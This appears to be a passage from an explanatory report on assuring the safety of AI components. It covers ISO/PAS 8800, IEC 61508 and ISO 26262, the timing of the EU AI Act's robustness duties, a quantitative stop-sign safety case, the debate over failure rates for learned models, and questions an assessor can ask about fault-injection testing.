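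ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO (2024) describes its scope as risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which builds a safety argument for a language model in a car, found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for that use.

All three texts are due to change. As of December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition mentions AI, but its general part limits its AI requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 also remains current, and ISO (2026) lists part of its successor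 as a draft. According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the new edition is expected in 2027, with software requirements adapted to machine learning. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and already plans to revise it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It says that redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*), and the word "may" lets providers achieve robustness in other ways. The Act describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its set limits (*Recital 75*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Article 15 sets no coverage figure and does not mention fault injection.

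These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

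The mammogram reader would probably fall under the 2028 date. The warehouse robot would come under the EU's machinery law, which must include equivalent AI requirements by that date. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. A shop's order agent would not normally count as high-risk.

### A safety case for stop signs

A list of passed tests doesn't show that a system is safe enough. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind that link. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with such an argument.

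*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a car that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The claim is that the car has a less than 0.2 per cent chance of missing a sign without giving a warning. To support this with 99.99 per cent confidence, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 representative images of stop signs.

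The test says nothing about signs outside its scope, such as a new design or a sign across the French border. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the network misses all of these. If *p*<sub>test</sub> is the highest miss rate consistent with the test and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the share of signs outside the scope, the overall miss rate is at most

*p*<sub>test</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>.

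If *p*<sub>out</sub> is 0.05 per cent, the test has to show a miss rate below about 0.15 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, which allows only a little over 100 misses.

The weakest part of this argument is *p*<sub>out</sub>. Engineers can estimate it partly from where cars have driven and how often signs change, but the estimate also depends on expert judgement. If the true share is 0.2 per cent, the test could not support the claim even if the network made no mistakes. The share also tends to grow as roads change, so the safety case gets weaker even if nobody alters the car.

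An assessor should also ask where the 0.2 per cent target came from. Kläs and colleagues assume that ordinary safety analysis can supply it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for similarly assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for its AI component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

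### Can a failure rate describe a learned model?

The stop-sign argument treats a network's mistakes much as engineers treat chip failures, and safety specialists disagree about whether this makes sense. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that it doesn't. Hardware wears out or suffers radiation damage at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf argues that treating them as random can't uncover the design problems that cause them, and that this objection applies even more strongly to learned models.

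Kläs and colleagues accept that a network's failures are systematic, but they still want to quantify them. Developers never remove every fault, and those that remain add to the system's overall failure rate. Learned models are likely to have many such faults, and statistical testing can estimate how often they will cause a failure.

ISO 26262 is hard to apply here because it treats hardware and software differently. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that the standard accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures but treats every failed software test as serious. A network almost always fails some of its tests. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that learned models are statistical by nature and therefore subject to random errors too.

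Much of the dispute is about what is random. If a car's network can't recognise an overturned lorry, it will fail every time it is given the same image. The traffic is random, and it determines how often the car meets such a lorry. A failure rate for the network therefore applies only to a stated set of roads and conditions, and can be wrong elsewhere.

Khlaaf is right that coverage measured with hardware faults gives no information about a model's own mistakes. But Kläs and colleagues are also right that a rate measured on representative inputs is useful evidence. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the calculation by Kläs and colleagues requires the same definition. This is feasible for an agent that only answers questions about orders. Khlaaf considers the risks of a general-purpose model impossible to assess without such limits.

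Another approach is to certify a simpler monitor around the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. A simpler monitor is easier to prove correct, but the share of the model's errors it catches still depends on the inputs.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should find out who chose the faults, because a team that picks faults to suit its own check will get a good result, as in the training test that used the bit flips its detector handled best. The fault list should predate the results and include past incidents and suggestions from outside the team. The team should also be able to explain which faults it left out and why.

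Tests should run the fallback from end to end, because an alarm in a log shows only that detection worked. Cloudflare's size limit also worked, but the proxy then crashed. The Netflix engineers built their platform partly because timeouts and fallbacks run less often than normal code, which makes them harder to trust. Good evidence is a record of one injected fault from injection to the safe state, with the measured time for each step. If a person has to take over, the test should include that person.

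A reader judging the evidence can check whether the testers made the monitors fail, for example by stopping a monitor, delaying it or freezing its output at "normal", to see whether anyone gets an alert. In the shop, this would mean switching off the time-stamp check. ISO 26262 has a separate measure for hidden hardware faults of this kind, with a target of 90 per cent at ASIL D. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the consultancy Gofore, reports that the new edition of IEC 61508 will clarify how to handle dormant failures in diagnostics.

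Netflix automates its experiments because every change to the system makes old results less reliable. AWS recommends running failure tests after every change in an agent's behaviour, blocking the release if the agent handles failures worse than before, and adding a test after each incident. An assessor can compare the versions of the model, prompt, tools and alarm thresholds in the test report with those now in use. If they differ and nobody has repeated the tests, the results apply to an earlier version of the system.
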